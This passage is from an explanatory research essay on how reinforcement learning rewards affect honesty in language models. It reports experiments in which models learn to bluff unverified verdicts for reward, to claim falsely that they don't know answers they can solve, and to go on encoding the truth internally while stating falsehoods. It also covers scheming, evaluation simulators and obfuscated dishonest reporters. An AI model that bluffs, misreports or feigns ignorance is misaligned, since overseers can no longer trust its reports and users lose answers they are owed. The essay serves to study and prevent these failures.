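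Even when truthful and untruthful answers to a question earn the same reward, training on other questions can therefore affect which one the model gives. Rewarding honest answers that developers can check might make the model more honest where they can't check, while rewarding successful bluffs could make it less honest. The next section describes measurements of this effect. If several settings of the weights still fit all the questions, a bias towards simple solutions may favour one of them.

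Economists have studied the same kind of movement in games. According to Binmore and Samuelson's *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection* (1999), many equilibria in models where players learn by adjusting their strategies belong to connected sets rather than being isolated points. The 1996 version of the paper explains that these are equilibria with the same behaviour in situations that arise and different behaviour in situations that don't. Small disturbances, which they call drift, can determine whether such a set is stable.

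A model's behaviour on questions that never appear in training can change without affecting its reward, and the developers may find out only after they deploy the model. Similarly, a shop may never see a thief because everyone expects it to prosecute. Its profits are then the same whether or not it really would, so its managers might gradually become lenient without noticing any loss until someone tries to steal.

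### What happens when rewards are random?

The most direct experiments on ties use rewards that contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and no KL penalty. They gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability, so right and wrong answers had the same expected reward.

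Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Before training, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. This share rose to as much as 95.6% after training, and answers with code were much more accurate than those without. When every answer received a reward of 0 instead, nothing changed, as the theory predicts for groups with identical rewards.

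Shao and colleagues attribute the gain partly to clipping. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping removes the incentive to raise a word's probability further once it has risen by a set fraction. If that fraction is 20%, a word with a probability of 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%, while a word at 85% can never reach its limit, which would be 102%. This could favour what the model already tends to write. With clipping switched off, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and separate runs improved or got worse by chance.

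Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a useful learning signal, though clipping does make the model's answers less varied. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, while Shao and colleagues had found little or no benefit outside the Qwen family. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm.

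The model may also have memorised some of the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not with a Llama model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic checking, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of the text, while the Llama model could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark without memorised problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes improvements in Qwen models to memorised answers that training makes easier to retrieve.

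Part of the gain didn't require training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least outperform the original model with a better prompt. Shao and colleagues found that making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. In their 2026 revision, they warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in ability.

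*Checking the Checkers* considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. In most of the disputed explanations, though, the starting model matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this by training a partly trained OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random symbols. The results differed sharply depending on whether the symbols came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper suggests that random updates can strengthen a useful behaviour if the model can already produce it in response to the prompt.

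A common habit isn't necessarily useful. Before training, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers, but those answers were 39.9% accurate, compared with 61.5% for answers without code. None of these experiments measured honesty, but if training on equally rewarded answers strengthens whatever a model already does most, it could make a mostly honest model more honest and a model that usually bluffs even more likely to bluff.

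## What happens when bluffing and honest effort pay almost the same?

When a bluff and an honest attempt earn almost the same reward, what the model learns depends largely on whether its honest attempts improve before it stops making them. Training on similar questions can also push the model towards or away from bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov measured both effects on the code-review task from the first section and a set of logic puzzles.

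In the code task, as before, a confirmed bug earns r and an unchecked verdict of "correct" earns b. In the puzzles, a model that says a goal doesn't follow from the given facts and rules must list everything that does, and it earns r if a program accepts the list. If it says that the goal follows but gives no valid proof, it still earns b. The researchers chose not to check the claim that a goal follows, to imitate the code task, where tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right.

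### Where do bluffing and trying tie?

Suppose the goal doesn't follow, and the model writes a group of n answers. In k of them it bluffs, and in the rest it attempts the honest answer. A bluff earns b, and an attempt, which succeeds with probability p, earns pr on average. Measured against the group's average reward, the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr-b)$$

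In any mixed group, training therefore favours the bluff if b is larger than pr and the attempt if pr is larger. It favours neither when pr/b = 1.

For puzzles with proofs two steps deep, the starting model had p = 0.77. With b = 0.6 and r = 0.737, the average reward for an attempt is about 0.57, so the ratio is 0.95 and the reward gap is −0.03. In a group with six attempts and two bluffs, the expected advantage is about 0.02 for a bluff and −0.01 for an attempt.

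Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on seven combinations of task and starting model, measuring p before reinforcement learning. They define honesty as the share of true verdicts on questions where the bluff would be false, and count a run as collapsed if its honesty ends at 20% or less. Every run with a ratio of 0.80 or below collapsed, no run with a ratio above 1 did, and results in between were mixed.

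The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and were trained for at most 200 steps. Most of the results closest to the threshold come from a single run. On code, where each setting had only one run, the threshold could lie anywhere between 0.95 and 2.

The rule also assumes a version of GRPO that, unlike the standard one, doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. The researchers calculate that dividing would move the tie for the two-step puzzles to r = b, a ratio of 0.77, because it magnifies honesty's small lead in groups where every attempt succeeds. They haven't tested this prediction.

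### Why can equal average pay lead to opposite results?

Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker, which gives a reward of r only for valid attempts, with a lottery that gives r at random. The chance of winning the lottery equals the starting model's success rate, so the average reward per attempt is initially the same under both.

| Puzzles | Ratio at the start | Honest at the end, with checker | Honest at the end, with lottery |
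|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 0.80 | 0% (three runs) | 0% (one run) |
| Two steps | 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% (one run) |
| Two steps | 0.95 | 68–85% (four runs) | 0–1% (four runs) |
| Two steps | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% (one run) |
| Three steps | 0.92 | 20–47% (three runs) | 0–0.2% (three runs) |

At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering. Attempts can overtake bluffs only if their success rate rises above b/r, which is 81% at this ratio. With the checker, it rose from 77% to 86% or 87%. The lottery rewarded valid and invalid attempts alike, so the model gained nothing by improving its attempts, and bluffs replaced them. At a ratio of 0.80, the success rate would have had to reach 97%, and the attempts died out long before that.

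Late in training, the checker accepted the model's attempts 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's. The researchers attribute about 11 of those points to improvement and 1 to the model attempting easier puzzles.

Close to the threshold, the outcome depends heavily on chance. The two checked runs at 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps, but only one recovered. For the three-step puzzles, the researchers predicted before training that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of ending at least 60% honest. None of the three did, but all ended much more honest than the lottery runs. A developer who compares only the average rewards at the start would miss these differences.

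### How do neighbouring questions pull the model towards bluffing?

Calling a program correct is a bluff only if the program has a bug. Half of the programs in training had no bug, so calling them correct was right and earned b, while claiming a bug earned nothing. The same weights produce every verdict, so learning to approve good programs also makes the model more likely to approve buggy ones.

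Bottman and Oblomkov derive a condition for when a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs. It is an approximation that replaces the influence of each program on each other program with averages. On code, the condition is

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b} > 1+\kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_{\text{correct}}}{W_{\text{buggy}}}$$

Each W is the sum of h(1 − h) over the programs of one type, where h is the probability that the model calls a program buggy. This term is 0.25 when the model is evenly split on a program and 0 when it always gives the same verdict. The coupling s compares how far updates on correct programs move the verdict on a buggy program with how far updates on other buggy programs move it. The rate p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model is still undecided.

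For one of the two code models, s was 0.89 and the ratio of the weights was 1.04, so κ was about 0.9. In terms of the plain success rate, pr/b had to exceed about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step. Once the model consistently gives the same verdict on the correct programs, their weight shrinks, κ falls towards zero, and the threshold returns to 1.

This explains why some runs get worse before they get better. At a ratio of 1.25, the same model caught 66% of the buggy programs before training, 26% after 10 steps and none after 30. By the end of training, it had recovered to 39%. The table shows the final results for both code models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coder and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

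| Ratio pr/b | Qwen: bugs caught | Qwen: correct programs approved | Phi: bugs caught | Phi: correct programs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

The last row shows the harm from rewarding the honest verdict too much. Training on the buggy programs then also affects how the models judge correct ones, and they call about half of the correct programs buggy. On a test set with equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, the Qwen model's overall accuracy was 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. The measured couplings had implied a ceiling of about 2.2 for this ratio.

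When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, the early dip disappeared. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model caught 92% of bugs after 10 steps. But after 30 steps it called every program buggy, including the correct ones.

The reward therefore trained these models to say "buggy" more often, which isn't the same as being more honest. A model that calls everything buggy would score 100% on the researchers' honesty measure. This weakens the hope that rewarding honesty on checkable questions will carry over to other questions, since the models may just be learning to give one verdict.

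Setting b to zero wouldn't help on code. Both verdicts would then get no reward on a correct program, and training on the buggy programs would probably lead the model to answer "buggy" there too. The puzzles have a better solution because either verdict can come with a proof. Runs that rewarded only valid proofs stayed 90–99.5% honest.

### Pay generously, then cut

A model that has improved should be able to stay honest with a lower reward. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest training with the checker at a ratio well above 1 until the success rate rises, then cutting the reward r. By their rule, the cut is safe if the new ratio, calculated with the improved success rate, is still above 1.

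On the two-step puzzles, the model first trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate to 87%. The reward was then cut to a level that gave a ratio of 0.95 at the original success rate. Because the model now succeeded more often, the actual ratio was 1.06, and the model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps. On the three-step puzzles, training rewarded only valid proofs for the first 200 steps, then switched to the reward whose ratio had started at 0.92. Three runs ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% without the first phase.

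The models on this schedule also had more training in total, and the three later runs all started from a single improved model. But there is some evidence that the check matters. With a lottery in the generous phase, the success rate stayed at 76%, and after the same cut honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

### Does a collapsed model still know the truth?

A false verdict is dishonest only if the model has the information to give the correct one. To test whether it does, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the starting model's activations for the two-step puzzles. The probe distinguished the two kinds of puzzle with 99% accuracy. They then applied it unchanged to the ten collapsed models trained from that starting model.

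Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. The distinction remained in the activations even though the models almost always said that the goal followed. This is good evidence that the models were bluffing and had not forgotten how to solve the puzzles, although a probe can read a signal that a model doesn't use as a belief.

But the probe wouldn't have worked as a lie detector without adjustment. Training had shifted its scores so far that, with the original cutoff, it too misclassified 55–98% of the puzzles on which the models were bluffing.

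### When "I don't know" is the safe answer

The same comparison applies to rewards that let a model decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. Adding λ to every reward doesn't change any advantage, since advantages depend only on differences. Abstaining then earns λ for certain, while an answer earns 1 + λ with probability p and 0 otherwise. The tie is at p(1 + λ) = λ, or

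$$\lambda = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Solving for p gives a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970: answer only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0, so abstaining ties only with an answer that is certain to be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a model that was asked for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing beats abstaining by only about 0.003 points on average. A penalty of 1/364 would produce a tie, and any larger penalty would favour "I don't know".

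Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school maths problems that it answered correctly 70% of the time. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same average reward when the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 2.34. With penalties below this tie, the model abstained on 1–3% of new problems. At 1.25 times the tie, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy rose past the 75% needed for answering to earn more than abstaining. At four times the tie, it abstained on at least 99%. These included every problem that it had solved in all eight tries before training, so a penalty meant to discourage bluffing had led the model to claim ignorance falsely on those problems.

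### Why does abstention spread to questions the model can answer?

Chow's rule applies to each question separately, so a rational model would keep answering the ones it finds easy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that training can make a model stop answering even those. They trained a small model on a mix of questions it answered well and questions it usually got wrong. On 500 of the easy ones, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, in all three runs. When they made the model answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The drop didn't happen when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so those questions had caused it.

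A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. If P is the probability of answering, v its log-odds and v₀ the log-odds in the reference model, the update to v is proportional to

$$P(1-P)\,\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

where m is the expected reward for answering. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both the reward and the pull back to the reference model. If P falls to 0.001, both lose about 99.9% of their strength. A larger model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

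Other papers report the same pattern. In *KARL* (2026), a fixed reward of +1, 0 and −1 made a model abstain too much early in training. It never recovered, because groups in which every answer abstains produce no update. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a model on logic puzzles with λ = 10. It abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, it eventually refused everything. Both results could depend on whether the model's attempts improve before it settles on abstaining, though Mohamadi and colleagues didn't test this.

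### Can training teach a model when to abstain?

Telling a model about the penalty may not be enough. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models still typically abstained less than 1% of the time. Training with penalties worked better. On competition maths problems, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions to 34%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

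Each of these models learned a single level of caution. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained one model to follow a confidence target, t, stated in the prompt. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so by Chow's rule answering and abstaining have the same expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is t. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

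He and colleagues attribute the failure of another team's earlier attempt partly to the way GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, this division cancels the effect of the penalty's size. When they restored the division in their own method, the target again had no effect on the model. Che and colleagues derive that when few answers in a group attempt the question, the division turns every penalty into an effective penalty of 1, so answering and abstaining tie at 50% confidence whatever the developers intended.

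*TIAR* (2026) starts from a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward too, answering and abstaining earn the same on average when the model has a 50% chance of being right. The paper then varies the reward for abstaining, which becomes 1 if all of the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. Answering and abstaining still tie at 50%, but the gap between them is twice as large at either extreme, so the reward separates easy questions from hopeless ones more clearly.

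Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change the objective instead. Success earns 1, a safe fallback such as abstaining earns c, and an error earns 0. In a maze task, a fallback reward of 0.1 taught the model never to use the fallback, while 0.3 or more taught it to do nothing else. They therefore maximise

$$(1-c)\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\big(1-P(\text{error})\big)$$

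The first term falls without limit as success becomes unlikely, so the training signal doesn't vanish when the model almost always falls back. If attempts succeed with probability q, the best policy is to always try when q is at least c, and otherwise to try a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. At q = c, where the ordinary reward produces a tie, this objective strictly favours trying. The drawback is that the model keeps guessing some of the time. With c = 0.8, a model whose attempts succeed 20% of the time would still try a quarter of the time. Even so, on a hard mathematics contest the method cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

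*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, so a model could get the maximum reward by never answering. The trained model abstained on only 55.2% of one set of factual questions, mostly ones it would have got wrong. The reward doesn't explain why it still answered the rest, so the cause must be the habits it started with or another part of the training.

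### Rewarding stated confidence

Che and colleagues recommend removing the decision to abstain from training. The model always answers and states its confidence, and developers later discard answers whose confidence is below a chosen level. Developers can train such a model with the reward from the first section, which Damani and colleagues used to fix the overconfident trivia answers. On six datasets it wasn't trained on, their model had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after training on correctness alone.

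The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If a correct answer earns α points and the model loses the squared error of its confidence, an accurately confident model with a chance p of being right expects

$$\alpha p - p(1-p) = (\alpha-1)p + p^2$$

With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time could raise its reward from −0.21 to 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues use α = 1, which removes this incentive but leaves the reward almost flat when accuracy is near zero, so improving from 0% to 1% accuracy adds only 0.0001. With α = 2 the same improvement adds about 0.01, so Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1. In their tests this avoided the collapse, and accuracy and calibration improved together, though they read the confidence from the model's activations, not its words.

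It isn't clear that this works better than training a model to abstain. He and colleagues compared their method with Damani and colleagues' reward plus a confidence cutoff. Their own method did better overall with a 30-billion-parameter model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it met the accuracy targets more closely but had a lower combined score for correctness and coverage. Both methods failed on obscure facts, where even the larger model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence stated in the model's reasoning.

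All of these rewards depend on the answer key, so they don't solve the problem of the engineer who always overlooks one type of bug. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model that approves a program with that bug at 99% confidence earns almost 1 point, while a model that correctly reports the bug at 99% confidence loses 0.98.

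## Should a preference for simple solutions favour the honest model?

A preference for simple solutions favours the honest model only if putting the model's own knowledge into words is simpler than predicting what the judge will say. Nobody has measured how complex either task is in a large model, and either could plausibly be simpler.

### The optimistic argument

Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, describes a hope he had often heard from machine learning researchers. Developers train a model to do some task and to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. The training answers fit both the direct translator, which reports what it knows, and the evaluation simulator, which predicts the judge's marks. Learning tends to settle on the simpler of two solutions that fit equally well. Answering as well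 as you can seems simpler than predicting what somebody else would say, so training should produce the direct translator.

Every premise of this argument is empirical. Whether both policies fit the data depends on the labels. Whether training prefers simple solutions, and in what sense they are simple, depends on how neural networks learn. Whether honesty is the simpler policy depends on what the model already contains.

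Mistaken labels are the most straightforward problem, since they favour the evaluation simulator. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula that shows when this outweighs a preference for simplicity. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For N examples, a model p has an expected cost of

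$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label caused by its imperfect predictions. The first cost is fixed, while the second grows with the data.

Suppose the direct translator is 1,000 bits shorter than the evaluation simulator, and the judge makes a predictable mistake on one yes/no question in 1,000. The evaluation simulator predicts every label. The direct translator can at best allow for a 0.1% chance of error on each question, so it needs about 0.011 extra bits per label. After about 88,000 examples, those extra bits cancel its 1,000-bit advantage. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. If developers keep adding data and never deal with the judge's mistakes, training eventually produces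 the evaluation simulator, however strongly it favoured honesty at first.

Marty and colleagues tested their formula on images of handwritten digits. In one setup, a watermark predicted the labels better than the digit's shape did, but only in the environments that the training data covered, and a network had to memorise many patterns to use it. The theory predicts that a network will rely on the shape when it has little data and switch to the watermark when it has more, and the networks did so. A judge's quirks resemble the watermark because they are hard to learn and help only while that judge does the marking. But the networks tested were small image classifiers, and nobody has shown that a language model trades honesty for accuracy at the point the formula predicts.

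### What does each route add?

The honest model might not be simpler, even with perfect labels. Christiano points out that a model whose work involves people already has to predict them, and could reuse that ability to predict the judge. If the model uses unfamiliar concepts, answering honestly also requires rules for translating them into ordinary language, and these rules could be long.

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger (2021) compares the two models more precisely. Both contain the same world model W and draw conclusions from it in the same way, so they differ only in the last step. The direct translator turns the question into a statement in its internal language, checks whether that statement is among its conclusions, and puts the result into words. The evaluation simulator looks for a conclusion of the form "the person gives answer A to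 question Q" and repeats A. The simulator can treat Q as a string of characters without understanding it.

Hubinger assumes a simplicity prior, under which every extra bit of description halves a model's starting probability. The shared parts cancel, so the prior favours honesty when

$$K(\text{translate} \mid W) < K(\text{simulate} \mid W)$$

Here K(· | W) is the number of bits needed to specify the last step for a model that already has W.

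In Christiano's illustration, the world model takes a trillion bits, the direct translator adds 10,000 and the evaluation simulator adds 1,000. The 9,000-bit difference is less than a hundred-millionth of the total, but it makes the evaluation simulator 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the direct translator. The table's first row shows his figures, and the other two rows use invented ones.

| What the model already contains | Bits for translation | Bits for simulation | Simpler policy |
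|---|---|---|---|
| A model of people, with no reusable dictionary | 10,000 | 1,000 | Evaluation simulator |
| A model of people, with a reusable dictionary | 500 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
| No model of people | 10,000 | 50,000 | Direct translator |

Hubinger thinks a world model that includes people very plausibly contains most of the dictionary already, since it has to predict how they use language. He gives two cases where this wouldn't help. The model might predict people neuron by neuron, which would make it hard to extract what their words mean. Or it might contain a clear account of how people turn facts into words, including the mistakes they make. The simplest way to reuse that account would copy the mistakes, so the resulting model would answer just like the evaluation simulator.

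A commenter on Christiano's post adds that a correct answer can usually be worded in many ways. If training rewards the exact words a person would use, even an honest model has to predict people's wording, so it gains less simplicity by not simulating their judgement.

Christiano proposed a way to offset the added complexity of honesty. The model has two outputs, one that translates and one that predicts the person, and learns both before it fills in the details of how people behave. Those details must make the two outputs agree on the checked questions. If a randomly chosen account of people would use language correctly with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, this requirement saves 10,000 bits in describing the right account. The two outputs together take 11,000 bits to describe, so the net total is 1,000 bits, the same as for the evaluation simulator alone.

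That only removes the simulator's advantage. Christiano would give the honest model an advantage by adding questions that an ordinary labeller gets wrong and a more careful process gets right. If predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits, the honest model has a 1,000-bit advantage, though Christiano calls the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic". Hubinger then found several ways for dishonest models to exploit the same saving. In one variant of the method, the outputs must agree only on questions that the modelled person could understand. A model of a person who understands nothing meets this condition automatically, which Hubinger considers close to fatal for that variant.

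### Penalties meant to favour the direct translator

In the vault example, a reporter answers questions using a predictor's calculations. Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would fall more heavily on the evaluation simulator, and then for a case where each penalty would favour the wrong reporter.

A penalty on complexity may favour the direct translator only while predictors are fairly simple. The direct translator needs only a dictionary, while the evaluation simulator needs a whole model of a person. That model stays the same size as predictors improve, but the dictionary may grow. A predictor might represent a room as rigid objects, as molecules or as fields, and the rule for counting the people in it could get longer at each level. The dictionary could eventually become longer than the model of the person.

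A penalty on computing time could favour the direct translator for a different reason: it can look up something the predictor has already worked out, while the evaluation simulator has to work through everything the person would infer from the video. This advantage disappears if the training questions require only easy inferences, or if the predictor is so large that every lookup involves reading a great many of its variables. Developers could choose harder questions, but some of these, such as reading an encrypted message, would be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues still found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, because a clever dataset might make reusing the predictor's work the fastest way to answer.

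They also considered penalising the reporter for all the computation behind the parts of the predictor it reads. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The evaluation simulator needs the rest of the forecast to determine whether a viewer would notice. But suppose the thief first hacks the camera, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor then works out what people will believe before it works out whether the theft happens. A reporter could say "the diamond is safe" once it has established either that this is true or that people will believe it. That reporter can answer sooner than the direct translator, but it is wrong if the theft goes ahead.

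Training could also penalise inconsistent answers. If a reporter describes tampering in one video but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is harder to see, it is probably simulating a viewer. An evaluation simulator could avoid the penalty by also working out which answers would look consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is always possible, but they describe their argument as far from conclusive, since keeping false answers consistent across many videos might take more computation than honesty.

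The Alignment Research Center's competition for ELK solutions attracted 197 proposals, many of which rewarded a reporter for being useful to another AI system. That system might try to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Honest answers should help because they carry information about what really happened, whereas the evaluation simulator gives the same answers whenever the videos look the same. But a dishonest reporter could hide that information in its choice of words. If developers strip out the wording, it could still encode the information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

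Tests that look for an ability to predict people fail to detect the obfuscated simulator described earlier. Cryptographers consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that it is useless for anything except running it. Scrambling makes the simulator longer, but if the direct translator is long enough, the scrambled simulator is still simpler.

Most of these counterexamples assume that predicting the judge is much simpler or faster than translating. If translating is easier, an ordinary preference for simplicity already favours honesty and the penalties aren't needed. The penalties would matter most where the two are about equally difficult, and the counterexamples give little evidence of how often a penalty would work there.

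### Do more weight settings implement the honest solution?

In a neural network, "simple" can mean that many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. If a solution fixes 100 of them and leaves the rest free, 2⁹⁰⁰ settings implement it. A solution that fixes 110 has 2⁸⁹⁰ settings, so a random search would find it 1,024 times less often. According to the volume hypothesis, training finds solutions that work on new data mainly because they occupy much more of the space of possible weights than solutions that don't.

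In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested this on small networks with weights of this kind. They estimated how well a typical setting of the weights that gets every training example right would classify new handwritten digits. The table compares this estimate with the performance of the same network trained by gradient descent on small batches of examples.

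| Training images | Typical perfect-fitting setting | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |

Gradient descent therefore adds a preference of its own, which matters most when few examples constrain the network. The gap also shrank in most of the other comparisons. The implications for honesty are unclear, because adding more checked questions doesn't separate the two policies.

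*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) applied the idea to a language model, Pythia 31M. It estimated the chance that randomly chosen starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained model at about one in 10^360,000,000. The negative logarithm of this probability is a measure of complexity, and it rose during training as the model learned more.

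Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to do well on its training images and badly on others. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied less volume, and the difference was detectable even on images where the two behaved alike. They hope such estimates could one day reveal hidden behaviour such as scheming. An evaluation simulator would be harder to find this way, because its errors follow from a coherent and possibly compact model of the judge.

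Current volume estimates are also probably too rough to compare the two policies directly. Christiano's 9,000-bit difference corresponds to about 2,700 orders of magnitude, while the basic estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too low. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how accurate their improved version is.

### What does counting possibilities prove?

Some researchers argue from the number of possible solutions without measuring how much volume each one has. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of this argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

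The best-known example comes from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. In the strict version, there are more schemers than non-schemers among high-reward models, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out.

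In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody. In an earlier experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. That leaves 99,999,008 problems it never saw, each with 19,999 possible answers. Nearly all the ways of filling in those answers are wrong, so by counting, the network should have failed on new problems, but it didn't. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get equal probability unless there is a reason to do otherwise. The rule's results depend on how one divides up the possibilities, and they argue that the hazy version of the counting argument has the same flaw.

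The parody is convincing against anyone who counts complete sets of answers. Critics replied that we should count programs or weight settings instead. Suppose a program has room for 1,000 bits, and the rule for addition takes 100 while a table of memorised answers takes 600. The rule leaves 900 bits free and the table 400, so 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many programs implement the rule. Counting this way correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. But the result now depends on the lengths of the programs, so this is an argument about simplicity. Belrose and Pope think even an appeal to simplicity adds little without independent evidence, because if a description language gives short codes to likely solutions, "simple" just means "likely". Carlsmith also finds discussions of simplicity in this debate "often problematically vague".

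Carlsmith also responded that if there is evidence that training disfavours schemers, it would be better to argue directly from it. This seems right, and it makes the dispute about how networks learn.

Only one of the 1,048,576 ways to answer 20 yes/no questions that developers can't check matches the model's beliefs on all of them. For the reason given by the parody, this count is almost no evidence about the chance of an honest model. A weaker counting argument against honesty is more convincing. The model has one set of beliefs to report, but it could simulate many possible judges, from careless to extremely careful. According to the ELK prize results, these include judges more careful than any used in training, who can still miss some kinds of tampering.

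The success of neural networks on new data doesn't settle the matter in favour of honesty either. Belrose and Pope say that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as people want, because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. But the evidence for this comes mostly from questions whose answers people can check, and an evaluation simulator would do just as well on those.

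Belrose and Pope's more specific claims about learning are more relevant. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, which should make a sudden switch from good behaviour to bad less likely. An entrant in the ELK competition used a similar idea. Suppose a thief makes a series of attempts, putting a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers about the diamond hardly change from one attempt to the next. The evaluation simulator's answer is that the diamond has been stolen until the screen is too fast to see, when it abruptly changes to the diamond being safe. A bias towards smooth functions would make the evaluation simulator less likely to be learned in this case. But the predictor might store its conclusions as something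 like sentences, where adding a single "not" reverses the meaning. A small change inside the predictor would then make the honest answer change abruptly as well.

### Does pretraining make honesty the default?

Before honesty training begins, the model has already read a vast amount of text in which people mostly write what they think is true, so it has learned to connect words with facts. On the optimistic view, honesty training doesn't have to teach this connection and only has to point to an existing habit. The habit might also last. The Alignment Research Center describes a common belief that developers can make systems honest early in training, and that the systems will then stay honest because that takes smaller updates than switching to dishonesty. A KL penalty would also tend to preserve an initial lead for honesty.

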